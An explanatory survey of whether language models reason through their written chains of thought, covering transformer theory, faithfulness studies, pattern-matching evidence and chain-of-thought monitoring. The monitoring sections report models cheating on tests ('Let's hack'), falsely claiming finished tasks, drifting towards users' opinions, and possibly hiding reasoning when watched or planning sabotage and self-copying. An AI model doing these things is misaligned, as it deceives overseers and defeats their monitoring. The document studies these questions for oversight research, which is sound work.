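# Whether language models reason in the text they write: explicit reasoning, pattern matching or hidden computation

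## How a language model writes its reasoning, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many current models write out a series of steps before they answer a question. Researchers call all the text between the question and the final answer a chain of thought. It often looks like the working a careful student would show, and people tend to read it that way. Researchers disagree about whether it is the process that produced the answer.

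### From tokens to text

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates, Millière and Buckner (2026) write the probability to be learned as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a model might put the highest probability on "be".

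To compute that probability from the sequence, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention adds information about "class" to the list for "it". The numbers the model computes inside its layers are called activations. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The software adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again, so a chain of thought of three hundred tokens takes three hundred forward passes.

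In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each layer can use information from earlier tokens, but only what lower layers have computed. A written token goes back in at the bottom and passes through every layer again. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers at AI companies, universities and the UK AI Security Institute, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that information can get from higher layers back to lower ones only through the text. The steps a model writes therefore become part of its input, like the question, and can change what it writes next, though the design doesn't guarantee that any particular step will.

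Training a model only to predict the next token produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. A post-trained model is trained further, usually on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and sometimes on tasks with checkable answers.

### Where the chain of thought came from

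Written steps began as a way around a limit on how much a model can compute before answering. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer at once cannot use more computation on a hard sum than on an easy one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) kept the network unchanged and trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model learned to write that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then the answer, 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits, while models with one improved steadily with size. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. When the team had only 374 real programming tasks to train on, however, models with a scratchpad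 got 5% right, while models that predicted a program's output directly got 10%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced the extra training with eight worked examples in the prompt, such as one about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. Large models then wrote similar working for new problems. On a benchmark of school maths problems, this more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT model and the largest version of Google's PaLM. On problems that needed a single step, it helped very little or did harm. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with no steps. When the team had models write the steps after the answer, so that the steps could not influence it, the benefit disappeared.

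The same paper describes a chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" but leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning. Researchers have since argued over both the description and the open question. The team found some support for the description when they read 50 chains that had led one model to a correct answer, and all but two were logically and mathematically sound. But a good justification written after the fact would also show sound steps beside a correct answer.

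Companies have sold reasoning models since late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1. They train these models with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, using R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as its example. The model gets a problem and writes a chain followed by an answer, which an external program checks. The training then makes sequences that end in correct answers more likely and sequences that end in wrong ones less likely. Training of this kind typically checks only the answer, so it doesn't guarantee that the steps in between are correct. By contrast, Nye and colleagues had trained on steps from a correct algorithm, and Wei and colleagues had written the examples themselves.

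R1 shows users its whole chain of thought, but o1 hides its chain and sometimes shows a cleaned-up summary instead, which is a separate text about the chain.

### Readable, plausible, faithful, useful

People who praise or distrust a chain of thought may have any of four properties in mind, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Someone asks a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. The question comes from a forwarded email, and a colleague has typed "11:05, I think" at the bottom. The model writes that 85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, that 9:40 plus an hour is 10:40, and that 25 minutes more makes 11:05. It then answers 11:05.

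A person can read and follow the chain, but that is a low bar, since "Trains are usually punctual, so 11:05" is readable too. Readable chains also don't arise automatically. Kambhampati and colleagues report that DeepSeek's first version, which had only reinforcement learning, tended to mix English and Chinese in its chains, and that the company added data and filtering to reduce this before it released R1.

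The arithmetic is also plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines an explanation as plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and as faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Plausibility depends only on the text and its reader, so a reader can judge it without examining the model. A text can be plausible without being fully readable, since a page of dense notation can persuade someone who cannot follow it.

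Whether a chain is faithful depends on how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model took 11:05 from the colleague's note and would have answered something else without it. Then the arithmetic is readable, plausible and unfaithful, although every line of it is true. A chain that ran "the note gives 11:05, so 11:05" would be faithful, but a poor reason to believe the time. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that each step of a faithful chain matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, and that the chain disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They add that the steps should be logically sound, but concede that a model can reason badly. An accurate report of bad reasoning is surely still accurate, so soundness is better left out of the definition. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully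 Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet. A chain that gives the arithmetic but leaves out a note that only tipped the balance would then count as partly faithful.

Last, a chain can be useful for reaching the answer, meaning that the model gets the train question wrong more often without the written steps. Useful steps could still be unreadable, for example if they were in a private shorthand that no person could decode. Steps could also be faithful without being useful, if the model had already worked out 11:05 by the same addition in a single pass and then wrote an accurate account of it. Perhaps most often, the steps are readable and make little difference. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which analysed published results and ran new tests, found that prompting for written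 steps helped mainly on mathematical and symbolic problems and had limited benefit on commonsense questions. Those results concern prompted models, before reasoning models were in wide use, but they show that a model can easily write a tidy chain that does not improve its answers.

### The naive reading

Here, reading naively means assuming that a text means to a model what it would mean to a person reading it, or reveals about the model what it would reveal about a person who wrote it. A naive reader of a model's output takes the written steps to be the reasons behind the answer. This is understandable. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Alona Fyshe, observes that when a person thinks aloud, we can usually assume that the words match the thoughts. People extend this assumption to a machine that writes in the same style, although nobody has established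 that it holds there.

The best-known case comes from DeepSeek's report on R1, which drew attention to an "aha moment" when the model wrote that it had noticed something and then changed course. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person says "aha" to mark a sudden change of inner state, whereas for the model the next forward pass differs from the last only by one extra token in the input. Their objection describes the mechanism correctly but is less conclusive than they suggest. Whatever in the earlier text made "aha" a likely token is still in the input, and the activations it produces are still available to the next pass. We can't tell from the word alone whether it marks a real change in the computation or is a habit picked up from human writing.

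Some researchers make the same assumption. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and had a language model sort them by how they use it. They estimate that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain is a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. The overall estimate is rough because it depends on one model's judgement of selected excerpts, but the team checked the medical papers further, partly by hand.

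The naive way to read the input is to assume that a prompt means the same thing to the model as to the person who wrote it. The person with the train question sees a sum with some irrelevant text from an old email beneath it. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, in which the colleague's guess is as much a part of the input as the departure time. The model may well have learned to ignore such text, but the sender cannot know that from having ignored it themselves. The two mistakes also reinforce each other, because someone who never thought of the note as part of the question will not notice if the chain of thought leaves it out.

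### Three views, and the questions they answer

One view is that the written steps are the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is difficult enough, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. They acknowledge that the text may leave out reasoning that matters.

Another view is that models match patterns. Models produce text that is not in their training data, which rules out the cruder version of this view, that they repeat memorised text. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful version, in which models do well on problems close enough to their training examples but become unreliable further away, so a small change in wording can make their performance drop sharply.

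Others argue that the reasoning happens mainly in the model's activations rather than in the text it writes. Barez and colleagues argue that a transformer carries out many computations in parallel, so a single sequence of text is at best a selective and lossy summary of them. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) similarly treats the text as a partial interface to a process in the model's hidden states.

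These views mostly answer different questions: where the computation happens, what kind of computation it is, and whether the text reports it. They conflict when one is taken to rule out the others. In the train example, three things could be true of the same answer. The model might have written 10:40 and then used that written time to get to 11:05, in which case part of the computation ran through the text. It might have got from 9:40 to 10:40 by recalling a familiar pairing of times, without using a general method for adding them. And the colleague's note might have raised the probability of 11:05 without being mentioned in the chain.

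Wang compares three hypotheses: the text carries the reasoning, the hidden states carry it, or extra computation improves answers whatever form it takes. He leaves out pattern matching because he is asking what carries the reasoning, not whether it counts as reasoning. He favours the hidden states only as a default, and accepts that the text can matter more where a task forces the answer to depend on explicit steps. Barez and colleagues similarly concede that the text can be useful. A monitor that scans chains of thought for signs of bad intent can help even if the chains are incomplete, as long as some of the intent is written down, but a doctor who wants to know why a model proposed a diagnosis needs a fuller account.

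Part of the remaining dispute is about the meaning of "reasoning". Millière and Buckner describe demanding accounts on which a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. If models have no beliefs, they do not reason in that sense, whatever experiments on chains of thought show. Other accounts require only the right sort of process. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from procedures that work the same way whatever the content. On these process-based accounts, Millière and Buckner find increasingly suggestive evidence that transformers can reason in principle, but they leave open how far models trained on ordinary text do so in practice. They also reject the popular argument that models can only predict tokens because that is what they are trained to do. A training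 objective shapes a model but does not fully describe what the model ends up doing. Learning what it does requires testing it after training, for instance by asking about the same train in a country where an hour has fifty minutes.

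## The view that the written steps are the reasoning

One argument for this view is based on the transformer's design. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in one forward pass. To compute a longer sequence, the model has to use its text as working memory, much as a person uses paper to multiply two long numbers, so the written steps are part of the computation.

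### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball sits under the third of five cups, and the prompt lists two hundred swaps: 3 with 5, 1 with 2, 5 with 4, and so on. A model can write down the ball's position after each swap, which gives 5, 5, 4 for the first three. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so a model deep enough to compute one entry can compute all two hundred by writing them in order.

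A model that must answer at once has the whole list in its input but only a fixed number of layers to process it. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, instead of going through them one at a time. Two hundred swaps would then take eight rounds. But each doubling of the list adds a round, and the model cannot add layers to match. No known method works for lists of every length in a fixed number of rounds without an impractically large network, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

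Long lists are not always hard in this way. If someone either turns a coin over or leaves it alone at each of two hundred steps, the model only has to count the turns and check whether the number is even. The order of the turns doesn't matter, as it does with the cups, so the model can count them in parallel.

### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that circuits suit transformers because both compute in layers, with the work in each layer done in parallel. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The gates may take majority votes, and their number may grow no faster than some power of the input's length. The class NC¹ lets the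 number of layers grow with the logarithm of the length, as it does when a model pairs up swaps, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), and much of the theory depends on this, but it is unproved.

An earlier proof had established that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far written steps lift that limit. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before it answers. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens, and TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to t(n). Their main result, ignoring logarithmic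 factors on the right, is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The left half holds because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step the machine takes. The right half limits what the text can add. Together with a similar limit on memory, this gives a different result for each length of chain:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve | Example |
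|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ | The coin |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory | No known problem where this helps |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can solve | The five cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Large systems of linear equations |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Five states are enough for the ball.

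These results assume that the number of digits in the model's internal numbers can grow with the logarithm of the text's length. To show what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise the attention mechanism, so that each part of it spreads its weight evenly over some tokens and ignores the rest. They stop a token from attending to itself and slightly generalise how the model rescales its activations between layers. The upper limits hold with or without these changes. The claim that a linear number of steps increases what the model can compute assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical.

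Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar gap for two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. All numbers were taken modulo a prime so that each fits in one token. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and the same logarithmic precision, they showed that no transformer can solve either task at every problem size without written steps if its number of layers is fixed and its width is limited by a polynomial in the problem size. With written steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, at a width that doesn't grow with the problem. The steps are ordinary mathematical working, with one operation per line.

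Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the most general construction in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer writing T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, because each pass can compute one gate and write down its value. Later passes read that value as input, so all the layers are available to compute the next gate. The internal numbers can have a fixed number of digits, and the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. But the theorem allows different weights for each input length, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

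They also proved the result behind the cups example. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer that answers without written steps can decide, for lists of every length, whether a series of rearrangements returns five objects to their starting positions. The result covers transformers with logarithmic precision, fixed-point numbers and any polynomial width. A transformer can solve the problem if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. The result also applies to following a single ball under the cups, because a network that could follow one ball could follow five in parallel and check that each returned to its starting position. Any rearrangement of five cups can be made with at most four swaps, so the result holds even when the cups are only swapped in pairs. The proof would not work for four cups, because it uses an algebraic property that rearrangements of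 four objects lack.

Some of the theoretical results don't depend on unproved assumptions. Li and colleagues showed that if the model's numbers have a fixed number of digits and it rounds after every operation, a model that answers at once fails even the coin problem when the problem is long enough. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that longer chains keep increasing the range of problems a model can solve. For inputs of length n, any reasonable number of steps r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, some problems need more than r(n) steps but can be solved with r(n)^(1+ε). For example, some problems can be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in n. They use conditions on the model similar to Merrill and Sabharwal's, but derive the result from a theorem about Turing machines proved in the 1960s.

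### From theorems to trained models

A theorem of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered at once mostly got about 20% right, the rate expected from guessing among five options, while models trained to write each intermediate arrangement solved the task well. The written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the team trained a third group to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. That group did worse than the models that wrote, which suggests that the benefit comes from reading the results back. To save computing time, the team scored the writing models on whether they could predict every token of a correct chain, rather than having them write one unaided.

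Feng and colleagues found a similar gap on their two tasks and two standard programming problems. Models that didn't write out steps mostly scored below 60%, while models that did learned full solutions and handled inputs longer than those in training. In both studies, though, the researchers trained the models on correct chains of steps. The experiments show that a transformer can learn from such examples to compute through text, but a reasoning model largely has to find useful steps for itself.

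The theorems also don't establish how long a problem must be before a model needs to write out steps, because they concern inputs that grow without limit, while real models have a maximum input length. A model could in principle combine a thousand swaps in ten rounds by merging neighboring pairs in each round, and large models have dozens of layers. Whether trained models do anything like this has to be measured. The theorems show only that, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, any given model will need to write out steps once the problem is long enough.

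### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues use the theory to distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, or it may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

The difference matters most to someone watching for bad behaviour. A model that needs to write out its reasoning will fail at the task if it stops, but a model that only tends to do so could stop and still succeed. It might stop because training rewarded shorter chains, for example, or because it learned that someone was reading. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious harms to require written reasoning, because an AI system would have to plan at length to sabotage a project or copy itself to another computer undetected. They leave open whether this is true of the worst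 harms in general. Some dangerous actions take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability of the written steps to a "natural language prior". A model trained on vast amounts of human writing tends to use words as people do, even when it is writing for its own later passes. The need to write the steps down would not be enough to make them readable. Korbak and colleagues report that models caught cheating in tests have often written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. They also say it is unclear how much of this happens because models need to write their reasoning down and how much because they tend to do so anyway.

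### Predicting behaviour from the chain

If much of the computation happens in the chain of thought, someone who reads it should be able to predict the model's behavior better than someone who sees only its actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They used a second model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, as a monitor. It saw only the chain of thought in one condition, only the actions and final answer in another, and everything in a third. The work included 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

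There were three types of evaluation. In some, the researchers changed the prompt, for instance by adding a patient's own guess to a medical case, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, experts had listed every known way to solve a mathematics or physics problem, and the monitor looked for one of them in the chain of thought of a model that had answered correctly. The rest tested whether the monitor could spot a known property of the outcome. For example, a model must have cheated if its program passes the tests for an impossible coding task.

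The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that always raises the alarm gets 0, and one that guesses by coin toss gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The evaluations with altered prompts need an adjustment, because a model might have given the same answer without the change. In the paper's example, a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a tip and 85% of the time with one. The tip must account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or about 71%, of the answers that match it. A monitor gets the full score for detection if it flags at least that share.

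Monitors that saw only the chain did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, at every level of reasoning effort tested. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, because its actions were relatively informative and its chains were the least informative of any model compared. Monitors that saw the chain, actions and answers together generally did best. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have found chains from other OpenAI models easier to interpret. But *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports an advantage of chains over actions in looped models, which run their layers several times for each token.

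Two further results fit the idea of text as working memory. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. When the team trained models of different sizes, a smaller model that wrote more could also nearly match a larger one that wrote less, while being much easier to monitor, as one would expect if the larger model did more of its work in its activations. The comparison is rough because the team trained each size only once and one model's results were clearly out of line with the rest.

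The monitor missed a number of lies in one set of tasks, where some models claimed to have finished even though their tools didn't work or essential information was missing. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie probably takes no written reasoning. OpenAI also reports very low scores on a test of whether a model's moral verdict on a real-life story shifts towards the user's opinion. Such a shift presumably takes little working out either. In both cases the model didn't need to write down the relevant reasoning and apparently tended not to.

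Monitors improved when the researchers asked a model afterwards whether it had done anything wrong. They improved much more when they saw both its reply and the new chain of thought than when they saw only the reply. So a model's chain of thought can reveal more than its reply to the user.

Guan and colleagues did not set out to show that chains are faithful, and their measure doesn't require it. A chain could predict cheating well because the model tends to write about cheating whenever it cheats, even if the sentences don't help cause it. The finding supports reading the chain to detect cheating, but it is weaker evidence that the steps are the reasoning.

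### Why a failed faithfulness test may prove little

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the experiments that led many researchers to distrust chains of thought tested for the wrong thing. They mostly checked whether the answer depends on the chain alone. Testing whether a chain describes how the model reached its answer would require knowing how the model reached it, and nobody knows that.

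He points out that an answer can fail this check even when the chain is faithful. For example, a model may work out an easy answer in its first pass and then accurately describe how it did so. A chain can also pass the check but mislead its reader, if it contains a hidden message alongside its apparent argument.

His main example concerns experiments that alter a chain of thought to see whether the answer changes. In it, a machine takes over your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, so the language most commonly spoken in Paris is... Then it lets go, and you have to finish the sentence. If you say "French", you contradict what you have just said, and the experimenter marks you as unfaithful. You would pass by saying "Italian", which you know is false. A model whose answer doesn't follow a corrupted chain may likewise be correcting the chain.

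The post also compares reading the chain with studying a model's activations. Researchers who change one part of the activations often find that other parts compensate, and they don't conclude that the first part was meaningless. A chain of thought has the further advantages that it is already in English and that any long computation has to pass through it. A row of dots doesn't normally help a model as written steps do, which suggests that the content of the tokens matters. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, makes the related practical case that incomplete chains can still give a monitor enough information.

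This is a good argument against disregarding the chain, but it gives less reason to trust it. The author later added that he had misdescribed one of the two main studies he discussed, although he thought his conclusion survived. He had written that the biased models' chains stayed roughly the same while their answers changed, but the chains also changed to argue for the biased answers. Because these chains gave reasons for a conclusion that the bias had helped to select, they are poorly compared to a person who merely leaves something out of an explanation.

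### How far the argument reaches

A model that needs its text could still use words to mean something other than what a reader would take them to mean. Suppose that in the cups puzzle it wrote "apple" for the first cup, "pear" for the second, and so on. It would rely on its chain just as much and be just as accurate, but a reader would see a list of fruit. In Li and colleagues' construction, the written tokens are only the values of logic gates, which a reader couldn't interpret without the circuit diagram. Feng and colleagues proved that readable working is enough for their tasks, but not that a model must use it.

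Whether models write readable reasoning can be tested. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored high on both. This is good evidence that those models write readably, but a model may not have reached its answer through the steps it wrote, even if a person could.

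The argument from depth doesn't apply to problems that fit into one pass. With only three swaps, a model may compute where the ball is before it writes anything, and the places it then lists could be correct even if it didn't use them to find the answer. Even with two hundred swaps, the text only has to include the part of the computation that is too deep for one pass. If someone has typed "cup 4, I think" under the list, the model needs a long chain of written steps to follow the swaps, but it can copy the guess in a single pass.

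## The view that models match patterns

A transformer can carry out a general procedure by writing out its steps, but that doesn't show that trained models do so. On the pattern-matching view, a model instead reuses fragments of solutions from training, so its success depends on how familiar a problem's parts are rather than on its logical structure. Adding times in a country with fifty-minute hours is a simple test. A train that leaves at 9:40 there and takes 85 minutes arrives at 11:25. The method is the same as with ordinary hours, and the numbers are no harder. A model with a general method for adding times should get both versions right, but one that has only learned which times usually go together may answer 11:05 to both, which is correct only with sixty-minute hours.

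The fragments can be fairly abstract. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suggest in *GSM-Symbolic* that models look for the closest match in their training data and can match kinds of reasoning steps as well as particular words. The paper defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, because a model could reach a familiar one from memory.

### Piecing together partial computations

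In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of matching in multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. They drew each calculation as a graph that links every intermediate result to the results it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. A model could learn the procedure that produces the whole graph, or learn many small pieces of such graphs and combine them.

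GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication questions right without special training. Researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions up to a fixed size. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it on the written steps as well did not help with larger questions, and neither did continuing to train it long after its accuracy had levelled off. This longer training cost $50,000 without the steps and $40,000 with them.

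To test for reuse, the team counted how often each partial computation, meaning an intermediate result and all the steps leading to it, occurred in the training data. Partial computations behind correct answers occurred significantly more often than those behind wrong answers. The models had also learned shortcuts. For example, the last digit of 7 × 49 depends only on the 7 and the 9, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. Models often got such digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

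When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training set, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so those answers did not follow from the steps as written. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many of these products with their answers in its original training.

The link between familiar fragments and correct answers is only a correlation, since the team had no access to the models' activations. Common fragments may also be easier. Transformers do not always fail on larger problems, since Feng and colleagues' small models handled inputs longer than those in their training.

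Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about long calculations. Suppose a model makes a new mistake at each step with probability ε, and after a mistake recovers the correct value with probability at most c. As the number of steps grows, the probability of a correct result approaches a limit no higher than c/(c + ε). They assume that recovery happens only by luck, so c is tiny and long calculations almost always fail. A model that rereads and corrects its work could have a much larger c; if ε is 1% and c is 9%, the bound is 90%. The argument also applies to a person who knows the right method and sometimes slips, so it isn't evidence for pattern matching specifically.

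### Probable answers and improbable ones

A base model spends its whole training on next-token prediction, also called autoregression, so it learns to predict likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would affect a model's accuracy even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They expected models to do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a smaller extent, when the input is likely text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

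One task was to decode a cipher in which every letter is shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than a hundred times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, although both are equally hard to decode. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The table gives some of GPT-4's overall results.

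| Task | What the researchers varied | Accuracy, likelier case | Accuracy, less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

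If GPT-4 had only made random slips in counting letters, the apocalypse sentence would have been gibberish, but it was fluent English. GPT-4 seems to have relied on what English sentences usually look like where its decoding was uncertain. It must still have done some decoding, though unreliably, because it got 13% of the improbable sentences right, and a model that only guessed at plausible sentences would almost never get one right.

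The effect partly persists in a model trained on tasks with checkable answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, the model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. But the gap reopened on harder versions, such as sorting a list of words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

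o1-preview also used far more tokens for the second-letter acronyms than for the ordinary ones, even though it was about equally accurate. A person with a general method would probably also take more care with an unfamiliar task. The extra tokens therefore show that familiarity matters to the model, but they don't show that it lacks a general method.

### Whether "reasoning" is the right word

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the usual definitions of reasoning don't fit language models, however well they perform. Most of the definitions he surveys describe reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. He points out that a language model is a Markov kernel, a function that takes any input up to a maximum length and returns a probability for each possible next token. The training objective doesn't force those probabilities to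 obey logic.

He sets out what obeying logic would require. Write κ(·|x) for the model's probabilities after input x, and let t be any change to the input that preserves its logic, such as renaming the people in it. The model should then satisfy

V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε,

where V measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and ε is small. Similarly, whenever y follows from x by some rule of logic, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ small. A perfectly consistent model would have ε and δ equal to zero. Højer takes the approximate consistency of real models to be a regularity picked up from their data, and proposes calling what they do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

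The description is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A pocket calculator is also a Markov kernel, one that puts all its probability on a single output, and it does follow the rules of arithmetic. Describing a system by its inputs and outputs leaves open what procedure connects them. The training objective doesn't settle this either, as Millière and Buckner argue. Højer's two measures are more useful because they replace a yes-or-no question about a word with quantities researchers can estimate. He adds, however, that even these would show only how stable a model's outputs are.

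### School problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already run a test of this kind, based on GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because the problems are public, models may have seen the answers in training. The team turned 100 of them into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, giving 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

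Of the 25 models, 21 were more accurate on the original problems than they typically were on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Each model's accuracy also varied between sets, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B. The team took this variation as a sign that models match patterns, but chance explains much of it. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its accuracy on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points, so a 12-point gap between the best and worst of 50 sets is unremarkable.

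In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran this part of the study on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. After a correction for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in 4 of those 8.

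Different models seem to have failed for different reasons. Microsoft's phi-2 no longer showed the drop when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not always do the sums. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since there were only 100 original problems to compare with. But the re-analysis undermines the claim that changing names and numbers exposes a lack of reasoning in language models generally.

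Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to math word problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by as much as 65%, in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and o1-preview also declined significantly. Including eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, didn't restore the leading models' accuracy, though it helped some weaker models considerably.

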